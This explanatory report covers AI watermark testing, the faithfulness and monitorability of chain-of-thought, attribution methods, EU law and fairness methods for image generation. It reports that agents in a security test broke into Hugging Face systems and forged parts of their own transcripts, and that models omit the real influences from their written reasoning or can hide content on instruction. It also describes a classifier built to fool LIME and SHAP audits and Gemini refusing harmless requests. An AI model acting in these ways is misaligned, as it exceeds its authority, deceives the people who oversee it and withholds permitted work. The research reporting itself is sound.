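The hardest dispute to settle is whether the watermark can identify users. The published method stores nothing about the user, and Anthropic says its mark can't identify anyone. But if a company gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text to a customer by finding the key that fits. The text would contain no hidden message, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal that the company used separate keys. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that only an auditor with access to the company's key records could settle the dispute.

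They then tested the claims about quality on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SynthID-Text in the non-distortionary setting. Each model answered 500 questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it using the same random seed, and once without it using a different seed. Two unwatermarked answers to the same question also differ, so the third set showed how much variation to expect without a watermark.

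Before running the test, the researchers set the largest difference they would treat as no meaningful change. For prose, they allowed a 5% change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text. They also had a language model compare marked answers with unmarked ones, without labels showing which was which, and required the marked answers to win between 45% and 55% of the time.

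Both models passed easily. Perplexity fell by 0.3% on each, while changing only the seed raised it by 1.5% on Llama. The marked answers won 50.1% of comparisons on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, with ties counting as half. These results, from researchers outside Google, agree with the company's own trial on Gemini users. Neither study checked the answers for factual errors.

The results for code were less clear. The models wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems, and the researchers ran the programs against standard tests.

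| Code result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked programs that passed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Difference | +0.4 points | −3.1 points |

Nemecek and colleagues describe the loss as at most three points on one model. Three points is the best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval extends slightly beyond the five-point limit they had set, so the test didn't rule out a loss of more than five points on Llama. The result may also depend on the key, since a particular key can favour the wrong token at a crucial point in a program. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the loss on Llama was due to an unlucky key.

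With false positives at 1%, the plain-average detector found the mark in only 39% of 200-token prose passages from each model, and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. OpenAI reports detecting its own watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology texts. The models, texts and detectors differ, so the figures don't show which method is better, but they do show that the Code's 200-token limit doesn't guarantee reliable detection.

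For code, detection was close to guessing. A marked program scored higher than an unmarked one 55% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Llama, where 50% is chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, because it had not changed any of the model's choices.

The programs were also short. Fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's reached 200 tokens, so the Code would not require a watermark on most of them. A provider could fail to detect nearly all such programs without breaking the Code's rules. The experiment is weaker evidence about the long files that programmers now have AI write, where a weak signal can build up over more tokens.

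A company might also switch the watermark off wherever the model has little choice about what to write next, to avoid damaging code. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no company discloses whether it does this or how much of its output goes unmarked as a result.

### Looking for Claude's watermark without the key

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tested whether an outsider can tell if a model has a watermark, using only ordinary requests to Claude. The test relies on the idea that, under a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always push the model towards the same words.

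In the basic test, the tester asks the model to copy the start of a sentence, such as "I ate 3333", and finish it with a random fruit from a list of four. The tester combines ten openings with nine strings of digits and repeats each of the 90 requests many times. An unmarked model may choose peaches more often after one opening than another. If a model chooses the same fruit more often after a particular string of digits, whatever the opening, a watermark is a possible cause.

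This test, which other researchers had published, detected the watermark Desyatirikov had added to a small open model. It did not detect one in any of ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, although in one set-up the model's choices varied too little for the result to be informative.

Desyatirikov found a possible reason. The standard SynthID-Text software checks for repeated runs of tokens only in the model's answer, but a small change makes it check the user's prompt too. Digits copied from the prompt then count as a repeat, and the software leaves the next word unmarked. When Desyatirikov made this change to the open model, the test no longer detected the watermark, although it remained active elsewhere. This result doesn't show that Claude works the same way.

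Two attempts to repair the test also failed:

- Desyatirikov described the digits instead of writing them out, for example as "twelve copies of digit 3". The test then found a "watermark" in the unmarked open model, because naming a digit changed which fruit the model liked.
- Desyatirikov asked for two sentences with either the same digits or different ones, so that only one version would contain a repeat. This worked on the open model, but on Claude it gave a positive result for both Fable 5.1 and Haiku 4.5, which was unmarked at the time. The wording of the request had already changed the first fruit that Claude chose.

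In the final design, Claude received a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and was asked to write it without the spaces. The unspaced number was new text, and only its last digit varied. Desyatirikov decided in advance that a result would count as a detection only if it was positive for Fable 5.1 and negative for Haiku 4.5, and if Claude's refusals did not depend on the digits.

Changing the last digit shifted the share of answers naming Fable's favourite fruit by up to 57 percentage points, averaged over the sentence openings. The largest shifts were 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, another model that was unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some final digits more than twice as often as others. Those refusals could have created the pattern if they removed certain answers more than others, so the planned verdict was inconclusive.

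By November 8, Anthropic had added Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 to its list of watermarked models, which happened to allow a better experiment. Desyatirikov sent both models the same prompts again and also tried two newer models, and none of them refused.

| Model and date | Listed as watermarked | Largest shift | Result of the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | Yes | 57 points | Positive, but refusals voided the verdict |
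| Sonnet 5, September | No | 12 points | Negative |
| Sonnet 5, November | Yes | 47 points | Inconclusive |
| Haiku 4.5, September | No | 7 points | Negative |
| Haiku 4.5, November | Yes | 13 points | Negative |
| Sonnet 5.5, November | Yes | 48 points | Positive |
| Haiku 5.5, November | Yes | 39 points | Negative |

The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence that the test found a watermark. The same digits now made the same fruits more likely in both Sonnet 5 and Fable, with a correlation of 0.86, and the two newer models had similar patterns. A shared key would explain these similarities. A natural bias toward certain digits would be unlikely to appear in an existing model between September and November unless Anthropic had changed something else about it.

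The size of the shift is much weaker evidence, because an unmarked open model, Qwen3-8B, shifted by 59 points under the same design. Haiku 4.5's result is also unexplained. The model's known problem with changed sampling settings doesn't apply, because Desyatirikov used the defaults. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's pattern but keeps the original verdict of inconclusive.

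If the patterns do come from the key, two customers could help check whether Anthropic traces customers by running the same test and comparing their results. Matching patterns would suggest a shared key, and different patterns would suggest separate ones. Neither paper tried this. The comparison could never rule out a special key for a few people, so it would not replace the audit that Nemecek and colleagues want.

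The method is also a poor substitute for a detector. It takes thousands of artificial requests per model, and a positive result would not show how often the company's detector finds the mark in a real AI-written essay or wrongly finds it in one written by a person.

### The case for an imperfect duty

The Code's drafters argue that two imperfect marks together are much more effective than one. Suppose platforms strip the metadata from 80% of AI pictures and editing destroys the watermark in 10%. If the two losses are independent, only 8% of pictures lose both marks. A common duty to mark also reduces the competitive disadvantage of doing so. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the rules can tighten as the technology improves.

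Critics reply that a company can satisfy the rules without informing anyone. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, and that most people cannot reach the detectors. Nemecek and colleagues warn that watermarking could become an empty "compliance ritual" if companies remain the only judges of their own systems. They ask for five things:

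1. Companies should release matched outputs with and without the mark, and detectors that report scores.
2. They should disclose their settings, including any rule that switches the mark off.
3. Accredited auditors should inspect the keys, and people should be able to dispute a detector's result without relying on the company alone.
4. Everyone should use the same test protocol, with results for each language and type of content.
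5. Companies should offer a common way to query their detectors.

The criticism is much stronger for text than for pictures. Google has opened its SynthID Detector to the public since Ball wrote, although few people may use it. Plain text has only one layer of marking, so the drafters' main argument doesn't apply to it. If a detector flags someone's essay, that person may have no access to the detector and no published error rate to cite in their defence.

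The Code does specify some of the missing pieces, contrary to what Nemecek and colleagues say. It sets the February 2027 deadline for making detectors work together, and it provides for independent researchers to have free access to detectors with no limit on the number of requests. With that access, researchers could measure how often a company's detector misses marked text and wrongly flags human writing, even if the company never published the figures. They still couldn't compare Claude's answers with and without the mark, or inspect the keys. Article 50(7) allows the Commission to impose binding common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but so far the Commission has judged it adequate.

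## Records that explain an output, and whether a model's written reasoning can serve as one

Watermarks and metadata can help show where a text came from, but a rejected job applicant usually wants to know why the hiring tool gave them a low score. Companies keep several kinds of relevant records, but most show what happened without explaining much about why.

### Four kinds of record

The table applies four kinds of record to the hiring tool described earlier.

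| Record | Contents for the hiring tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Training data, intended uses, test results, known weaknesses | Whether the provider tested the model for hiring or warned against it | What happened to any one applicant |
| Event log | Résumé, instructions, model version, settings, retrieved documents, tool calls, summary, score, any change by the recruiter | What went in, what came out and who acted on it | Why this résumé got this score |
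| Attribution | Words in the résumé, or features inside the model, ranked by estimated influence | Which parts probably mattered | Whether the estimate is right |
| Written reasoning | The text the model wrote before or alongside the score | What reasons the model gave | Whether those reasons produced the score |

An event log can settle many disputes without anyone having to explain how the model works. Suppose the software that converts résumés to plain text dropped the second page of an applicant's file, which covered ten years of work history. The log would contain the shortened text, so the applicant could prove that the model never received that page. If the tool searched the web and retrieved a page about someone else with the same name, the log would show that too.

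*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes explainability, which makes a system's workings understandable to people, from auditability, which lets an outsider check the system against a standard. Logs and documentation mainly serve auditability. An auditor can use them even when nobody can explain the model, but only if someone has kept them. The paper reports that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and too time-consuming, and that documentation requirements are vaguer in AI than in fields such as healthcare.

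### Why a complete log doesn't explain

A log of every calculation the model made would be exact and complete, but nobody could read through it to find out whether the applicant's name had lowered the score. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so the log for a 300-token summary would contain about 4 trillion.

A log can't establish by itself what caused an output, because it records only what happened and not what would have happened with a different input. To find out whether the name on a résumé mattered, an investigator has to change the name and run the tool again. The log makes this test possible by preserving the original résumé, instructions and settings.

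Suppose the investigator runs the résumé 100 times under each of two names. The average scores are 6.1 and 6.6, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14, so the gap of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The name affects how the model scores this résumé. But the investigator can't say that the name caused the 6 on file, because the model sometimes gives a 6 under either name.

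### Why the same prompt can give a different output

The most obvious reason is that the model chooses each token partly at random. To reproduce the summary exactly, an investigator would need the random numbers as well as the prompt, and commercial services don't usually supply those numbers.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest token, should remove the randomness but often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

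The cause was rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A server that handles many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model selects, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

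The model may also have changed or become unavailable. In July 2026, AI agents that were running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that investigators from the evaluation group METR could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators had the agents' transcripts but could not rerun the agents. An employer that rents a model could be in the same position when the provider retires it.

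The log is still evidence of what the tool produced. If the employer kept the original summary and score, nobody needs to reproduce them. Investigating why the tool produced them is harder, because it requires many runs and a model that is still available.

### What EU law asks for

The AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. It specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of a hiring tool has to decide how much of each prompt and output to log. The logging requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for employment systems, along with most other high-risk duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

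Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it, but doesn't have to describe the model's internal workings. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right also covers decisions a person made with the help of AI.

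The start date of Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date of August 2, 2026, and the postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers only part of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The right therefore seems to apply already. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so a rejected applicant may struggle to rely on the right before December 2027.

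The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and the dispute went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, as Case C-203/22. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling.

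The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand how it used her data and to challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, neither is a detailed account of every step. The 4-trillion-step log would therefore fail as an explanation in law as well as in practice. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must still give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

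Paragraph 66, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, refers to the principles the company "actually applied" and the specific result they led to. That is close to a legal requirement that an explanation be faithful to what the company did. A fluent reason that a language model made up afterwards would not meet it.

In the example, the recruiter never reads the low-scoring applications, so it would be hard for an employer to argue that the recruiter, not the tool, rejected them.

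### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. It could give a court or an applicant the explanation they want if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the answer. To check this, researchers need to know the cause, and the easiest way to know it is to supply it themselves.

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is the likely cause. They then count how often the written reasoning cites the hint as a reason for the answer.

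Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Biasing the models towards wrong answers lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

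They also tested social stereotypes. The models read a short story about two people from different groups, with weak evidence that one had done something wrong, and then read it again with the evidence swapped. A model that relied on the evidence would change its answer. The models often blamed the stereotyped person both times, citing the evidence when it fitted the stereotype and playing it down when it didn't. Each explanation looked reasonable, and the bias was visible only when the researchers compared the two. Models in hiring tests have likewise favoured applicants by race or gender without mentioning either.

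Those models wrote their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Later "reasoning models" are given extra training to solve problems this way, which might make their reasoning more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the researchers estimated how often this happened and corrected for it.

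Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The models acknowledged it less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens, against 1,439 for its faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

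The experiments measure whether the reasoning mentions one known influence, so the rest of the reasoning may have been accurate even when the model left that influence out. They also don't show that the models were hiding anything deliberately, since a model may be unable to report what affected its answer. If reasoning used as a record mentions an applicant's age, that is a good reason to investigate, but the age may have mattered even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

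### Written reasoning in late 2026

The tests have changed since then. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026), for example, ran six evaluations on 12 models. A separate monitoring model reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer and tries to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint or a stored fact about the user influenced it. This is a less demanding test than requiring the reasoning to state the influence explicitly, because a monitor can pick up indirect signs.

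By that standard, written reasoning can be very useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported in December 2025 that monitoring it can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and answers alone. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the reasoning may contain such information because training usually rewards only the final answer, which gives the model little incentive to keep out of its reasoning what training discourages in its answers. A simpler argument is that if a model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, it must rely on at least some of those steps to reach its answer.

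Both arguments are getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the question in its pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are declining, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

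Models have also become better at leaving content out of their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models could omit specified content when told to, though they had trouble continuing to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that this result applies only to models given explicit instructions, and that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

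In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better text prediction and some changes in model design increase a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase its control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the link between control and monitorability varied with the task and the evaluation, which is a reason for caution about the proxies. More directly, OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed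 about theirs.

Most of this research concerns dangerous behaviour by AI agents, but it also matters for hiring. Summarising a résumé is much easier than solving a 40-minute maths problem, and a current model can probably do it without writing any reasoning. The argument that a model's output must depend partly on its written steps therefore gives little assurance for résumé summaries.

The employer may not have the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the main providers' documentation from May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could return the reasoning, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted it by default. An employer that files a summary therefore has a model's condensed version of reasoning that may itself have been unfaithful.

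Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three improved. In ordinary models, the training also made reasoning a better guide to whether a response would be unsafe.

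That could help people who monitor models, but a reason can predict an output without having caused it. If the hiring tool writes "limited management experience" whenever it is about to give a low score, the phrase predicts the score even if the applicant's name lowered it.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions that must all hold before anyone can rely on monitoring. Each condition depends on the one before it, so if several indicators worsen together, the first failed condition in the sequence shows where monitoring began to fail. An employer could use the indicators to check whether a given model's reasoning was worth keeping on file.

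### Attribution methods and how to fool them

Attribution methods don't depend on the model's own account. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, change the input and watch the output.

LIME makes many altered copies of a résumé, for example by deleting random words, and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple formula that estimates the score by adding up a weight for each word, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Words with large weights probably had a large effect on this applicant's score.

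SHAP divides the score among the parts of the input using the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose a tool gives an empty application 5 points, one with only a degree 6, one with only work experience 7, and one with both 9. Adding the degree first raises the score by 1, and adding it after the experience raises it by 2, so the degree gets the average, 1.5. Experience adds 2 or 3, depending on the order, and gets 2.5. The two shares add up to 4, the difference between 5 and 9. An input with hundreds of words has too many combinations to try, so software estimates the values from a sample of them.

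Both methods need a number to explain. If the model writes a summary instead of giving a score, the analyst has to choose something to measure, such as the probability that the model writes "limited" before "management experience". Different choices can give different rankings.

A more serious weakness is that altered copies often look nothing like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building a classifier from a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector that guessed whether an input was real or an altered copy.

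- If the input looks like a real person, apply the biased rule.
- If it looks like an altered copy, apply the harmless rule.

One of their tests used records of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. The biased rule used only race, and the harmless rule used a feature unrelated to race. When the researchers ran LIME on the biased rule alone, LIME ranked race first every time. With the disguise in place, LIME ranked the unrelated feature first, although the classifier still judged every real defendant by race. The attack worked less consistently against SHAP.

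The experiment used simple classifiers and tables of data, not language models, and it required deliberate deception. But a vendor accused of discrimination has a motive to deceive, and an auditor who saw only the LIME results would have cleared the system. Realistic test cases are harder for a tool to recognise. For example, two complete résumés that differ only in the name both look like real applications.

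### Tracing features inside the model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside the model between input and output, as Anthropic did in two papers published in March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their method builds a more readable approximation of the model out of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable idea, such as "Texas". It then produces a graph of which features influenced which others for a single output.

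The researchers can test such a graph by intervening in the model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence that the Texas features influenced the answer than a mention of Texas in the model's written reasoning would be.

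The method has also revealed unfaithful explanations. To add 36 and 59, Claude combined one pathway that approximated the answer with another that computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach.

The method's coverage is small. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts, so this doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model's behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest readable approximation predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 2,000 hiring scores would take 6,000 hours to explain, or about three years of one person's work, and probably more because a résumé is much longer than those prompts.

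Despite progress since then, these tools are still not used routinely for the hardest cases. According to Henry, Google DeepMind's specialists acknowledged in late 2025 that most current methods still did badly on large models carrying out long, complex tasks. Henry also searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident and found no mention of interpretability or the model's activations. *Astra is hard to monitor* complains that OpenAI had no promising replacement for reading the written reasoning, although the company was investing in other methods.

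### What imperfect records are good for

Logs and written reasoning can help investigators even though logs don't reveal causes and written reasoning may be unfaithful. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and written. They could reconstruct much of the incident without seeing inside the model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts investigations of this kind as one of three parts of oversight, alongside audits before release and monitoring during use. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter similarly say they think AI that nobody can monitor would undermine accountability.

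In the same case, the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. According to Henry, METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. A log is much better evidence if the system it describes cannot write to it.

Records also help an investigator assign responsibility without knowing how the model works. Suppose applicants with career breaks end up low on a recruiter's list. If the log contains an instruction from the employer to prefer unbroken work histories, the employer is responsible. If the applicants' scores fell on the day the provider replaced the model, the provider needs to explain the drop. If the tool scored them well but the recruiter moved them down the list, the recruiter is responsible.

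A model's stated reason can help someone appeal even if it isn't what led to the model's decision. A rejected applicant who reads "limited management experience" can point to eight years as a manager, and the employer then has to correct the decision or find a better reason. People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but employers still have to give reasons, partly because anyone can check them against the facts.

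An appeal works only when the stated reason is wrong. If the applicant really has little management experience, the appeal will fail, even if the tool doesn't penalize the same gap in applicants with other names. Neither the applicant's log nor the model's reasoning would show this unequal treatment. To find it, an investigator would have to compare the scores of many similar applicants, or change the names and run the tool again.

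## Google's withdrawn image feature and the methods for making generative models fairer

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had obtained pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini appeared to refuse to draw white people. In a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias".

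The errors came from an attempt to make the pictures fairer. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's account. Gemini's users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show one. Raghavan, a senior vice president, named two things that went wrong:

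- The tuning did not allow for requests where a range of people is clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period.
- Over time the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

The first fault explains the Viking images, and the second probably explains many of the refusals. Raghavan did not say what the tuning had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was in the model itself, in hidden instructions added to users' requests, or in both. Google let users generate pictures of people again in August 2024 with a newer model, starting with paying subscribers.

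### The skew that Google was trying to correct

Untuned image generators have a measurable problem. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for faces of people in 50 occupations, from senators to cosmetologists. Automatic classifiers then sorted the faces by gender and race. For each occupation, the researchers calculated

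bias = the average of |share of group i − share of group j| over all pairs of groups.

With two genders, the score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when every picture shows the same gender. Stable Diffusion averaged 0.67, equivalent to a split of about 84 to 16. With four racial groups, the highest possible score is 0.5, because when one group fills every picture, three of the six pairs of groups still have equal shares, at zero. Stable Diffusion averaged 0.42, so one group usually filled most of the pictures. The model also drew every senator as old, which here meant about 40 or over.

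Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found Stable Diffusion exaggerating the links between gender and occupation in its training data, so the skew in its pictures may not simply reflect who does these jobs. They worry that such pictures spread a skewed view of the world and restrict opportunities for minority groups. Their experiment measured the skew but did not test those effects on viewers.

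### Five places to intervene

A developer can act on this skew at five points, from collecting the training data to choosing which outputs the user sees.

| Where the method acts | Example for images | Example for text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add pictures of female welders | Add copies of sentences with "he" and "she" swapped | Nobody can balance every topic, and retraining is expensive |
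| Training objective | Penalise batches of pictures that miss a chosen mix | Penalise different answers to requests that differ only in a name | The developer has to choose the target in advance |
| Internal activations | Remove the signal for gender from the encoded request | Remove a similar signal inside the network | The request may need the information |
| Prompt | Add "female" to some requests for a doctor | Tell the model to avoid stereotypes | The rule may apply to the wrong request |
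| Selection of outputs | Make extra pictures and keep a balanced set | Lower the probability of stereotyped words | Every request needs more computing |

Nobody can say what balanced data means for a model with thousands of uses, even though balancing the data sounds like the most thorough remedy. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites the EU's AI Act as an example. Early drafts would have required the data for high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors, but the final law requires this only "to the best extent possible".

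Methods that edit activations treat gender as a direction in the model's internal numbers. If x is the list of numbers that represents a request, and v is a direction of length 1 that separates "man" from "woman", the software replaces x with

x′ = x − (x · v)v.

The new list has no component along that direction. Researchers have used related edits to reduce bias in language models that screen job applicants. But an image generator still has to draw a face, and removing the signal for gender doesn't make it draw men half the time.

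Prompt methods need the fewest resources. Shen and colleagues describe one that adds "male" or "female" at random when a request names an occupation on its list. It has no effect on other occupations. Prompt methods could also cause errors like Gemini's, since a rule that varies the race of every soldier would apply to German soldiers in 1943 unless a second rule excluded them.

Selecting from finished pictures does not require changing the model, but it can be slow. If nine in ten of the model's pictures of a job show men, the system has to make 20 pictures on average to get two that show women.

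### Fine-tuning an image model towards a chosen mix

Shen and colleagues changed the training objective. Their method lets a developer state the mix of people that the pictures should show, then trains the model to produce it:

1. The model draws a batch of pictures for one occupation, 24 at a time when the target is gender.
2. A classifier estimates how likely each face is to belong to each group.
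3. The software draws a set of labels at random from the target mix and assigns them to the pictures so that the total change is as small as possible. It averages over such draws and leaves out pictures whose label remains too uncertain.
4. Training pushes each remaining picture towards its assigned label.

Suppose 20 of 24 welders look male and the target is an even split. About eight of the 20 have to change, and the software picks the ones whose gender the classifier predicted with the least confidence.

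Nothing so far stops the model from ruining the pictures, so the full penalty has three parts:

L = L_align + λ_img L_img + λ_face L_face.

L_align measures the distance from the assigned labels. L_img grows as a picture differs more from what the original model would have generated from the same starting noise. L_face grows as the face looks less like real faces. The two λ values set the weights of L_img and L_face.

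Training on this penalty failed at first. A diffusion model makes a picture in many steps, and the usual calculation traces the effect of each adjustment through all of them. The effects multiply until they obscure the useful signal, and the model had not improved after 1,000 rounds of training. The researchers solved this by treating the input to each step as fixed, which removes the multiplication.

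The table shows the results when each method tried to balance gender and race together.

| Method | What it changes | Gender bias (0 to 1) | Racial bias (0 to 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| debiasVL | Removes directions from the encoded request | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Edits some of the model's weights | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Ethical Intervention | Adds a sentence on equality to the prompt | 0.55 | 0.35 |
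| Shen and colleagues | Fine-tunes the part that reads the prompt | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Shen and colleagues' method clearly scored best, and debiasVL made the bias worse. But Shen and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and the score measures exactly what they had trained their model to do. The improvement was also smaller on requests written in other styles. For 40 captions from a public collection, such as one describing an oil painting of a philosopher reading, racial bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

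Balancing one characteristic can skew another. When the researchers balanced race alone, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74. When they balanced gender and race together, the share of old people fell from 20% to 15%. They then added a target of 25% old people and reached 24.8%. They had to set that target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by generating young white women and old Black men.

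The training took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which is little computing compared with building an image model. An even lighter version trained only five artificial "words" placed in front of each prompt and still cut gender bias to 0.24. Fine-tuning the network that draws the picture had worse side effects, including damaged skin texture and some faces that the classifier counted as one gender but that looked like the other to a person. A version trained on several topics at once produced more faces that blended male and female features.

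The method's categories are also crude. It recognises only two genders and puts white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one racial group. A set of pictures could therefore score as perfectly balanced without showing any Latino or Middle Eastern people. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that sorting people by their faces may marginalise anyone with unusual features.

The penalty also makes no exception for requests where the target is wrong. The correction spread to new requests, as the researchers intended, so it could change the faces in a picture of the US Senate in 1850.

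More recent methods try to avoid retraining. FairGen, published in 2025, adjusts the picture's internal representation during generation. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) describes a method that also steers the mix of attributes during generation, for models that work without a written prompt. Developers still have to choose a target mix for such methods, but they can change it without retraining the model.

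### Correcting a language model as it writes

Developers can correct a language model's output at every token. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) run the model twice at each step, once normally and once with a sentence at the start of the text saying that what follows contains the unwanted content, such as stereotypes. Any word that is more likely in the second run is suspect, and the software makes it less likely in the real text.

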